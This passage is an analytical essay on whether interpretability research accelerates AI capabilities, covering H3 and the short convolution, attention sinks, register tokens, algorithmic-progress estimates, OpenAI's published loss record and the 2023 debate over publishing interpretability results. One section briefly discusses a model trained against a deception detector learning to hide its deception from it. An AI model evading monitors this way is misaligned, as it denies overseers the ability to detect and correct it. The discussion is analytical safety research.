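| Mamba | 7.48 | 46.8% | 12.9% | 25.7 |

Based, Mamba and the transformer were nearly equal on perplexity and common sense but differed widely on a task that depends on recall. Based did better than Mamba on that task but much worse than the transformer. H3 and Hyena recalled much less than Mamba with the same amount of memory. Fourteen months after H3 was published, it was no longer competitive at recall, which it was designed to provide.

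### The short convolution

*Mamba-3 Part 1* (2026), a post on the website of Tri Dao, a joint first author of the H3 paper, calls the "short convolution" a core component of most high-performing linear models (models whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text). A short convolution mixes each token's signal with those of the few tokens just before it. The post traces it to H3's shift component and says that the "smeared" induction heads in Anthropic's research inspired that component.

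Olsson and colleagues introduced smearing, the blending of neighbouring keys, to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. Designers then adopted it because it made models better at recall. This is the most direct route from an interpretability experiment to a widely used component among these cases. Dao might have a reason to present H3 as the origin of a popular idea, but he would gain little by crediting Anthropic instead.

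The same post gives reasons to limit that credit. RWKV-4, a separate architecture, had its own version, called token shift, and Mamba popularized the short convolution in its present form. Designers would therefore probably have had something similar without Olsson and colleagues, perhaps at about the same time. Mamba-3 replaces the separate short convolution with a more general rule for updating the state, which has a similar effect, and adding the convolution back made the model slightly worse.

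Hybrid models, which combine linear layers with full attention, have also lasted. *Mamba-3 Part 1* predicts that developers will mostly use linear layers in this way, because a fixed-size state makes linear layers worse at retrieval. Some large open models are already hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear layer, for three quarters of its layers, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba-2. Both types of linear layer include a short convolution. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models also use short convolutions.

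### The dispute over H3

H3 started an argument among people who work on AI safety. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents it as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The post predicts that H3 and Hyena will not bring advanced AI much closer and that architectures of this type are unlikely to become the state of the art. But it takes them as evidence that understanding AI systems better leads to more capable systems as well as safer ones, and it asks whether researchers should publish such work.

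Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the grokking study by Nanda and colleagues, replied below the post. He wrote that authors had credited interpretability for advances before, but that as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or "persisted with scaling". He cited the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more compute beat systems designed around human knowledge. Chan thought this applied to nearly every attempt to build extra structure into a neural network. He added that because so few advances last, each case is weak evidence about the general risk, and a single lasting one could matter a great deal.

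Potts holds that designs based on interpretability don't have to involve extra structure. His example is positional encoding, which is how a transformer represents the order of tokens. Researchers studied how models represented position, found the limits of the early methods and replaced them with ones that work for much longer texts. He argues that more compute alone would not have fixed the problem. Positional encoding is a good example of a lasting change, and the discussion of Chan's reply also lists it among the exceptions to the Bitter Lesson. But Potts attributes it to interpretability "in a broad sense", so the example doesn't show that anyone needed to identify a circuit.

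Chan's reply was right about H3 as a complete layer. By 2026, the linear models that *Mamba-3 Part 1* uses for comparison are Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, not H3. But the reply no longer holds as a claim about every advance inspired by interpretability, because the short convolution spread to most linear models and to hybrids with tens of billions of parameters. Chan gave the case more weight in March 2024, after Mamba had matched transformers in training compute efficiency. He called this line of work the strongest argument that mechanistic interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities, but doubted that it deserved much of the credit, because studying models on toy tasks was not new.

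Nobody has measured how much the short convolution contributes to a large hybrid, which would require two matched training runs, one with the component and one without. The contribution could be modest, because the hybrid's full-attention layers may already perform much of the same function. The small difference between the two hybrids in Fu and colleagues' experiment also suggests this.

### Register tokens and attention sinks

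Two of Potts's other examples came from people trying to fix a fault. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In 2023, Darcet and others at Meta and the French institute Inria noticed that attention maps from several large vision transformers, including Meta's DINOv2, had bright spots in empty parts of the image. About 2% of the patches had unusually large internal signals. The researchers trained simple classifiers on those signals and found little information about the patch itself but a lot about the whole image.

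They concluded that the models were using uninformative patches as storage. They fixed this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The bright spots disappeared, and the models improved at tasks that depend on local detail, such as locating objects. Meta kept the registers in DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINOv2. The researchers worked on computer vision and were debugging their own models, but they used a standard interpretability method, examining internal signals to find out what information they held.

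Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first few in a text, that receive a large share of a language model's attention regardless of their meaning. Xiao and others described them in 2023 while trying to make a model handle endless text efficiently by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. The model's predictions collapsed as soon as the first tokens dropped out of memory.

The weights of an attention head must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Models learn to put it on the first tokens, which are known as attention sinks. If those tokens hold 90% of a head's weight and are dropped from memory, the weights on all the others become ten times as large. Keeping the first four tokens in memory solved this problem without retraining. OpenAI's 2025 open models, gpt-oss, include a learned term in each head that allows it to attend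 to nothing, and their documentation cites the research on sinks.

| Case | Does the design's paper credit the finding? | Did a design step depend on it? | Does a leading model use the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | Yes. It credits Olsson and colleagues in the text. | Yes, though one of the two tasks is older. | No |
| Hyena | Yes, in the text | Partly. Recall tests guided the choice of convolution. | No |
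| Based | Only through the recall tests | Partly. The aim was better recall. | No |
| Short convolution | Yes, in Dao's later account | Yes in H3, but RWKV-4 had its own version. | Yes, in large open hybrids |
| Register tokens | The designers made the finding themselves. | Yes | Yes, in vision |
| Attention sinks | Yes, for gpt-oss | Yes | Yes, in OpenAI's open models |

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes a passage in which Hyena's designers, Poli and colleagues, say their work would have been impossible without research on the mechanisms of transformers. That passage isn't in the acknowledgements of the April 2023 version of the Hyena paper, although the main text cites the same kind of research as the basis for its tests.

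Attention sinks have the best evidence of all three kinds. Engineers found them when a failure led them to examine a model's internals. The finding also fits the narrow definition, because it is about what particular attention heads do in a finished model. The narrow definition therefore covers some findings that improved models, but most of the people who made those findings were not doing safety research.

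### Training on interpretability measurements

The designers of H3 and gpt-oss used findings about existing models to build new ones. Some researchers now want to use interpretability measurements during training. For example, Wang and Murfet's patterning, from 2026, uses measurements of a model's internals to choose the training data. The interpretability company Goodfire has argued more generally for using such tools to shape what a model learns.

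A common objection is that a measure becomes less informative once somebody optimizes for it. Suppose a detector uses a model's internal signals to identify most of its deceptive answers. If developers train the model to lower the detector's score, the model may deceive less, or it may represent deception in a form the detector misses. Both outcomes lower the score, so developers can no longer use it to tell which one occurred.

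The recall tests are a mild example. Designers selected layers that did well on a simple test, which then stopped predicting how well those layers recalled things in real text. The designers were only choosing among a limited number of architectures, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters and so has far more ways to improve a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Patterning is less exposed to this problem because it uses the measurements to select data rather than to reward the model.

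Designers who optimize for a single test can also keep components they don't need. *Mamba-3 Part 1* reports that small models without the short convolution learn the harder recall test from *Zoology* less easily, but retrieve information from realistic text as well as models that have it.

Arora and colleagues discovered the weakness of the older test because they also used a measurement that nobody had designed models for, the loss on repeated pairs in ordinary text. Developers who train on interpretability measurements could likewise keep some out of the training objective and use them only for checking. This protection weakens with repeated use, because a developer who discards every model that fails the check and trains new ones until one passes is also optimizing for the check.

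## What published training results say about the pace of progress

Developers measure a model's loss on text that they leave out of its training data. Many have published these losses, so researchers can compare models that different groups built years apart. Some use these comparisons to estimate which ideas made training cheaper. Others use the loss to forecast what a new model will be able to do, or to judge how fast AI is advancing and whether developers should slow down.

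### Estimating progress from published models

A new model can reach a lower loss because its developer used more compute or because methods have improved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried to separate the two statistically. They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two collections of text that many groups had used for testing. They then fitted a version of DeepMind's formula in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

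loss = E + A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the publication date in years, and a and b are the rates at which new methods reduce the number of parameters and tokens needed to reach a given loss. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed to reach that loss falls at a rate of a + b per year.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a result that takes 10²¹ operations would take an eighth as many two years later. They also found that increases in compute had reduced loss more than better methods had.

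The formula uses the date to represent all changes in method, so the fit gives an average rate of progress but doesn't show which changes produced it. Ho and colleagues estimated separately that the transformer was equivalent to between 3 and 46 times as much compute, so its importance remains very uncertain. Their formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one.

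### Testing the estimate with experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. (Neil Thompson worked on both studies.) If the estimate is right, undoing the main improvements of those years should make training less efficient by roughly that factor.

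They first ran ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a model, retraining it and calculating how much extra compute would make up for the higher loss. In small models, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain altogether. They judged from published estimates that innovations they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten. The combined gain was therefore less than a factor of 100, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

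Researchers found most of the missing gain by training models at a range of compute budgets. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformers' loss fell with a steeper exponent as compute grew. Many of the other innovations barely changed the exponent.

A small difference in exponents has a large effect over a wide range of compute. Suppose the reducible loss is proportional to C^−p with the old method and to C^−q with the new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(q/p), so the ratio of old to new compute grows as C^(q/p − 1). If p were 0.05 and q were 0.06, this ratio would roughly quadruple with every thousandfold increase in C.

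The other change whose value depends strongly on scale is the switch from OpenAI's division of compute to DeepMind's. The corrected DeepMind formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. At 10²¹ operations, OpenAI's law gives a model size of 4.68 billion parameters, and such a model needs only about 10% more compute than a well-proportioned one with the same loss, so a developer training small models would hardly have noticed the mistake. At Gopher's budget, 576 times larger, the law gives about 480 billion parameters, and the model needs about 3.4 times as much compute as a well-proportioned one.

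Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023 and attributed about 91% of the gains they could explain to these two changes, and most of the total to the move from LSTMs to transformers. Altogether they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain. That is less than a third of 22,000, but the figures are closer than that sounds because such gains multiply. A 22,000-fold gain takes between 14 and 15 successive halvings of the compute needed, and a 6,930-fold gain takes almost 13.

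The extrapolation is the weak point, because nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a 2023 frontier model. The result depends on a trend in much smaller models continuing across several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's exponent of 0.73 came from a similar trend, which the peculiarities of small models had distorted. The finding that the gain depends on scale is therefore more reliable than the figure of 6,930. The methods of 2023 were less than 100 times as efficient as those of 2012 for training small models but may have been thousands of times as efficient at the frontier, a difference that a single rate of algorithmic progress hides.

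### Better text and better recipes

An average yearly rate like that of Ho and colleagues can also include improvements in the training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of the text from that of everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of recipe and text, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per run.

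The models had trained on different data, so the researchers could not rank them fairly by their loss on one fixed text. They instead used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, although the scores were noisier than losses would have been. At the largest budget, six years of better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they helped about as much as a 44-fold increase.

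A halving every eight months would have given a factor of 512 over the same six years. The much lower figure fits the conclusion that progress has been slow for small models. This is only a rough check, because Patel and Han's earliest recipe already used a transformer, GPT-2, and they measured test scores instead of loss.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make larger runs possible, by preventing failures such as exploding gradients or running out of memory. A small experiment cannot measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text.

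The dependence on scale affects forecasts too. Some economists and AI researchers ask whether AI systems that did all AI research could keep improving themselves faster and faster on a fixed stock of computers. In many of their models, the answer depends on a ratio:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If r is high enough, progress speeds up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how historical data can inflate estimates of r. Suppose an idea saves 10% of training compute when researchers discover it, but cuts the compute needed by a factor of four after developers scale up a thousandfold. A historian would credit the idea with the factor of four, but it would never have saved that much on a fixed stock of computers.

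Davidson thinks the bias is small if a company compares each model only with its recent predecessor. In his invented example, a company triples its compute in a year and finds that its new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. When tested at the old budget, the new methods are still 2.5 times as efficient. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on how companies measure their own progress, which he has to guess. He asks them to publish the comparison.

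### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's 2023 forecast was of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Its engineers chose this measure partly because it is less noisy than most. They also forecast an ability directly, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve programming problems of a given difficulty. Most of these predictions were good. The main exception was the easiest group of problems, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

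Not every ability followed a trend. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones, so extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

OpenAI argued in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that accurate forecasts of capabilities are important for safety, because knowing before training roughly what a model will be able to do can improve decisions about alignment and deployment. It planned to register more such forecasts before its large runs and hoped that others would do the same. OpenAI's researchers had made a similar argument for the gradient noise scale in 2018, where the safety benefit also came from foresight. The argument's weakness in 2023 was that the most reliable forecast was for loss, while decisions about alignment and deployment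 depend on a model's abilities.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. These losses are for base models, which have learned to predict text in pretraining, the long first stage of training, but have not been through the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that improvements in text prediction are the key to understanding the course of AI, and that companies should adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

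Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plots the losses of 13 models on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code against the models' release dates. The fitted line, which can change slope once, falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as steep.

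The loss is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. On the fitted line, the loss fell by about 0.07 in roughly the three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

Under scaling laws, it is surprising for the loss to fall by more each year than the year before. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law implies that the reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year, so the absolute fall should shrink as the loss approaches its floor. A steeper fall means that compute grew faster than before, methods or data improved, or the measurement changed in some way.

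#### Reasons for caution

According to the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates an acceleration of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also left out a newer model that OpenAI has not released, so the steep part of the line is based on only nine months of releases.

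OpenAI's change of tokenizer is another possible problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which generally splits text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. Suppose the −ln p values for a piece of code add up to 600. The loss is 0.60 over 1,000 tokens but 0.67 over 900, although the model has predicted the code equally well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Correcting it would make the earlier slope steeper and the acceleration smaller, but it would not remove the break in 2026, since the tokenizer changed long before.

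According to the same blog, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. He argues that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code exaggerates their general improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide some evidence against Ord's objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of such models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing and found that the three sets of results correlated strongly, though OpenAI's models could be different.

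A less dramatic explanation comes from the LessWrong forum user gw (2026), who points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and had plenty of unused compute. The steep part of the line would then be a period of catching up. The fitted line falls by an average of roughly 0.05 a year over the four years, which would be a better guide to the long run than 0.156.

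Anthropic published its own losses on 4 December, and they fit this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's were nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so the levels of their losses are not directly comparable.

More data could resolve some of this uncertainty. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Plotting loss against release date combines the effects of larger budgets and better methods, which Ho and colleagues were trying to separate. OpenAI could presumably plot loss against compute, but outsiders cannot.

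### When loss and capability part ways

The acceleration in loss would matter most if abilities had accelerated too, but METR found no matching break in its own capabilities index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Techkoll describes a tentative explanation from three METR researchers, published on 5 December. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise test scores while the base model's loss hardly changes.

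Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Three of its four measures showed the change. The exception came from a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not emphasised. Yet OpenAI's loss barely moved in those years, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

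Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch estimates that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference represents more than a year of progress. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

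Pretraining loss is still a good measure of the base model, which developers build everything else on. But someone who tracked only OpenAI's pretraining loss between 2023 and 2025 would have missed one of the largest advances of the period.

### Loss as a limit

Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, describes Pachocki's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss would then determine when research on understanding models must succeed, but would not contribute to that research.

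Loss is a single number that stays useful as models outgrow one test after another. A limit on compute would miss improvements in efficiency, but a limit on loss would capture those that show up in pretraining. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's analysts, called loss a natural thing to track and to set limits on.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees problems with using it as a limit. Companies that could not lower their loss further would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment difficulties. They could also spend the wait finding better ways to train, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

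Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow progress. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for tokenizers. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so a limit on loss would have reduced the pace to about 52% of what it was, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

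He does not know whether this applies to the leading companies' models. It may well be optimistic, because under a cap those companies would move money and staff from pretraining to other methods, and progress at a fixed loss would speed up. Companies could also game a cap. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Real evasion would be subtler, and inspectors would need access to the base model and control over the test text.

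### One record, two readers

A developer planning a large run and an evaluator judging its risks can use the same numbers. The developer fits a curve to small runs, chooses the model's size and checks the large run against the forecast. The evaluator wants to know how strong the model will be, whether it will cross a limit and whether the trend has changed. Sorting research by its purpose therefore gave unstable results for loss curves. OpenAI even used much the same text, its own held-out code, both to forecast GPT-4 and to argue for limits in 2026.

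Publishing a loss record for safety reasons can also help competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that it gives them a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judges the need for shared safety measures to be more urgent. Raschka welcomed the chart as evidence from a leading company that pretraining still produces gains, which would also be useful to a competitor deciding whether to invest in a larger run. The publication could therefore be a capability externality, although rivals learn only that lower losses are possible, not how OpenAI reached them, and nobody has shown that it changed a company's plans.

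### Missing names and motives

Aggregate results can show that training became more efficient without showing who found the ideas or why. The formula of Ho and colleagues tracks progress only by the passage of time, so it can't distinguish gains that came from a theorem, a lucky guess or a finding about attention heads. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues identify the changes that mattered, but removing a component from a model doesn't show how its inventor thought of it. OpenAI's chart is even less informative because it doesn't separate the effects of methods and compute.

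More detailed logs exist for small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time, each record is published with its code and the names of its contributors. One of METR's *Notes*, from April 2026, separates the contributions of humans from those of AI agents. An early record came from the Muon optimizer. The log shows when an idea was contributed and by whom, but it leaves out failed attempts, and an idea that speeds up training for a small model may do little for a large one. It also doesn't record motives, so anyone who wants to know whether an improvement began as safety research has to read what its inventors wrote or ask them.

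## Whether understanding speeds up capabilities, under each definition

People who say that safety research speeds up AI capabilities usually point to an example, such as scaling laws or H3. An example can show that a finding improved models without showing that anyone looked for it for the sake of safety, or that the improvement wouldn't have happened anyway. The complete argument has four premises:

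- Origin: researchers were trying to understand AI, and they did so for the sake of safety.
- Improvement: their work made models better or cheaper.
- Timing: the improvement would otherwise have come later.
- Balance: the gain to capabilities outweighed the gain to safety.

The premises about origin, improvement and timing are enough to show that such research speeds up capabilities. Concluding that researchers should keep the work private, or not do it, also requires the premise about balance. The definition of interpretability affects only the premise about origin, because it determines what counts as trying to understand AI. But a case that doesn't meet that premise is not evidence for the argument, however much it improved models.

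### Five cases under three definitions

The table applies the premises to five cases. It judges H3 by the discovery that inspired it, induction heads.

| Case | Definitions that include it | Origin: a safety motive? | Improvement: better or cheaper models? | Timing: later otherwise? | Balance: more gain to capabilities than to safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal scaling | Broad only | None in the published reasons | Yes, a large one | Probably, by a year or two for the basic law | Unknown. Forecasts also serve safety. |
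| Gradient noise scale | Broad only | Partly | Yes. It made training faster and reduced trial and error. | Unknown. Large batches were already in use. | Unknown |
| Maximal update parameterization | Broad only | None in the published reasons | Yes. It made tuning cheaper. | Plausibly, since it came from a specialised theory | Probably, as its inventors described no safety gain |
| Muon | Broad only | No published argument about safety | Yes, though nobody has measured the saving in the largest runs | Unknown | Probably, for the same reason |
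| H3 | All three | Yes for induction heads, no for the design | Slight. Only the short convolution lasted. | Probably not by much | Unknown |

Under the narrow definition, H3 is the only one of the five that counts. The evidence of a safety motive is good, but the evidence of improvement and timing is weak. The developmental definition gives the same result, because H3's designers used the account of what induction heads do and didn't need to know how they form.

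All five cases count under the broad definition, and together they show that understanding can improve models. But the evidence of a safety motive is weakest for the cases where models improved most. No case clearly supports all four premises under any definition.

People discuss the cases in the table because they were successful or controversial, so the table cannot show how often safety research improves capabilities. Estimating that rate would also require counting the safety studies that nobody used.

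### Arguments that change the definition midway

One common argument takes its evidence from scaling laws and its conclusion about circuits:

1. Research on scaling laws greatly improved AI.
2. Research on scaling laws is research into understanding AI.
3. Circuit analysis is research into understanding AI.
4. Therefore, circuit analysis will probably improve AI greatly.

The first three statements are true if "understanding AI" has its broad meaning. The fourth doesn't follow, because two kinds of research can both count as understanding AI in this sense and have very different effects. Research on the edge of stability also counts, for example, but there is little sign that anyone has used it to train better models.

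Scaling laws saved developers compute because they could fit a formula to small training runs and use it to set up a large one. The argument would work if circuit analysis could be used the same way, but an account of the name-mover heads in Pythia-160M doesn't help anyone decide how large the next model should be.

The forum post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of research. It distinguishes improvements within the current approach, such as better settings, from discoveries that change the approach. Its author doubts that interpretability tools help much with improvements of the first kind, because developers can already try out small changes faster than the tools could guide them. The post gives scaling laws as an example of a discovery that changes the approach and that interpretability tools might help researchers make. The distinction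 is useful, but scaling laws are a poor example because researchers found them without such tools.

Findings about internal parts have sometimes led to components that developers of large models kept, as with attention sinks and the short convolution. This is a reason to expect more such components, but not gains as large as those from compute-optimal training.

Defenders of interpretability can make the opposite mistake by defining it to exclude every case that succeeded. Suppose a defender claims that interpretability has never improved a leading model. If a critic mentions scaling laws, the defender can reply that they don't concern a model's parts, which is fair under the narrow definition. But if the defender also dismisses attention sinks as engineering and the short convolution as architecture design, no discovery could count against the claim.

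Choosing the definition before looking at the results avoids this. Someone who chooses the narrow definition can exclude scaling laws but has to include attention sinks. The defender can still point out that the people who found attention sinks weren't doing safety research, but their motive doesn't change what they found.

### Sorting by motive and by content

Judged by motive, only two of the five cases count as work on understanding: the discovery of induction heads and, less clearly, the gradient noise scale. As far as anyone can tell, the discovery of induction heads has had only a small effect on leading models.

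*Request* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, uses motive as the test. It asks people to stop advancing the frontier of AI "by your own hands and for that direct purpose", and exempts alignment researchers who advance it as a side effect they regret. One reader objected that everyone who saw the post would claim the exemption. Soares acknowledged that some people who want to work on capabilities will persuade themselves that it is alignment research. Another reader replied that many people openly consider faster progress good and wouldn't need an excuse. The objection is still serious for a test based on motive, because motives are hardest to judge in people who say they work on safety.

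It is also unclear whose motive should count. In the comments on a 2023 post about publishing interpretability research, one reader saw no sign that Anthropic's interpretability team was trying to advance capabilities. Another expected the company's interests to shape the team's work, because the people around the team would be most excited by results that improved the models.

Funders can have their own aims for interpretability research. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists urges the United States to speed up this research so that the country keeps its technological edge and can use AI where mistakes have serious consequences. A laboratory funded for that purpose might run the same experiments as one whose funder wants to prevent a catastrophe. In their survey of the field, Sharkey and colleagues give it both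 scientific and engineering goals.

A test based on content asks only whether a given kind of finding improves models, regardless of who made it. Findings about internal parts pass this test more clearly than they do in the table, because findings about attention sinks and register tokens count. Content predicts effects better than motive does, since a developer can use a published result without knowing why the research was done. Motive matters more to a safety funder, who can stop only the research that safety money pays for.

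An argument can also mix the two tests by taking the motive from one case and the improvement from another. Olsson and colleagues had a safety motive, and Xiao and colleagues found something that OpenAI built into its open models, but the two cases together are not an example of safety research improving a leading model.

### The 2023 debate on publishing

H3 turned the general worry into a practical question about whether to publish interpretability research. Lawrence Chan recalls in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that people in AI safety were discussing H3 on Twitter as a capabilities advance, which led to conversations with Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher. In April 2023 they published *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023), with statements from several colleagues.

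Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability could improve capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it more capable, though they knew of no case where it had. A finding might give designers an idea, as happened with H3 and Hyena. A tool that showed whether a model had learned a concept could let developers fine-tune it in fewer rounds. They thought that most past advances had come from high-level insights and trial and error, and that interpreting particular networks had contributed very little beyond the H3 and Hyena papers.

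#### Selective circulation

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend sharing riskier results with smaller audiences. A researcher could send a risky result to a few trusted people and publish a safe one at a conference, with online forums and public preprints in between. They consider foundational insights the riskiest, because such insights could change how people design or train models. They see less risk in methods for detecting what a model represents, and very little in another example of a circuit.

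Their main reason for caution is that publication can't be undone. They also expect a few findings to have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. In favor of publishing, they argue that alignment probably needs many people building on one another's work, and that publication brings feedback and new researchers.

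This policy works only if researchers can recognise a risky result beforehand, and the short convolution suggests that this is hard. It was partly inspired by a modification that Olsson and colleagues made only as an experimental test. Someone checking their paper for dangerous ideas would probably have looked at its main conclusions and ignored the modification.

#### Keeping results closed

In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher James Payor argued for more secrecy, saying that whole classes of mechanistic interpretability aim to understand architectures in ways that would make them easier to improve. Payor also warned against seeking prestige for the field from capabilities researchers, who would give the most prestige to whatever helped them most. Payor thought Anthropic's research on transformer circuits should not have been public, but admitted that not much had come of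 it yet. Another commenter replied that work of that quality attracts many good researchers to interpretability, which could be a very large benefit.

Soares took a more moderate position in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). Soares thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But Soares expected that a field successful enough to matter for safety would come across serious capabilities improvements first, and would have to become private before then. Soares wanted researchers at different organisations to share results freely and promise not to use them to advance the frontier. In Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Soares said "magic coordination powers" would make this possible.

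The forum user 1a3orn disputes the idea that interpretability research loses little by being kept secret. 1a3orn thinks of interpretability partly as software, which gets better when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it, while people who think of it as theory imagine that a small group could find the crucial insight alone. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

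Six months is a guess, but most of this debate lacks any numerical estimate of the tradeoff. The reply is strongest for software and weaker for a finding like induction heads, which one group can explain to another in a document.

#### Openness

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, thought that publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was clearly good. Ngo suspected that the objections came from a moral rule against contributing to capabilities rather than from an estimate of the effects, and considered other problems much more important. Ngo may be right that other problems matter more, but this one could still be real.

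Neel Nanda, who led the study of grokking, cared more about which research people choose to do than about whether they publish it. Nanda wanted a large field that values scientific understanding and gives no special status to improving models. Nanda thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help capabilities work without adding to interpretability, and should usually avoid the project if so. Trying to foresee indirect effects, Nanda thought, would paralyse people, especially newcomers, whose first projects are unlikely to affect capabilities.

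Nanda's question is easier to answer than Hobbhahn and Chan's, but it would not rule out the case that started the debate. The induction-head paper helped the designers of H3, but it also added a great deal to interpretability.

Both sides cite the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. One commenter took this as a reason to publish, because a result adds proportionally more to the smaller field. A critic in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued instead that with so many people looking for ways to improve models, any useful finding will soon be used to do so. Someone replied that another way to reach a goal adds little when there are already many easy ones, whereas a single workable way to reach a hard goal could be very valuable. This reply holds if the finding gives capabilities researchers just another option, but not if it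 is better than what they already have.

#### Is interpretability special?

Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety at MIT, said in a statement in the post that the concern about mechanistic interpretability may be a special case of a concern about research in the science of machine learning generally. Casper added that many methods for making networks more interpretable make them worse at their task, so these methods pose little risk. Casper also thought that training models on human feedback was having a far greater effect on the world at the time.

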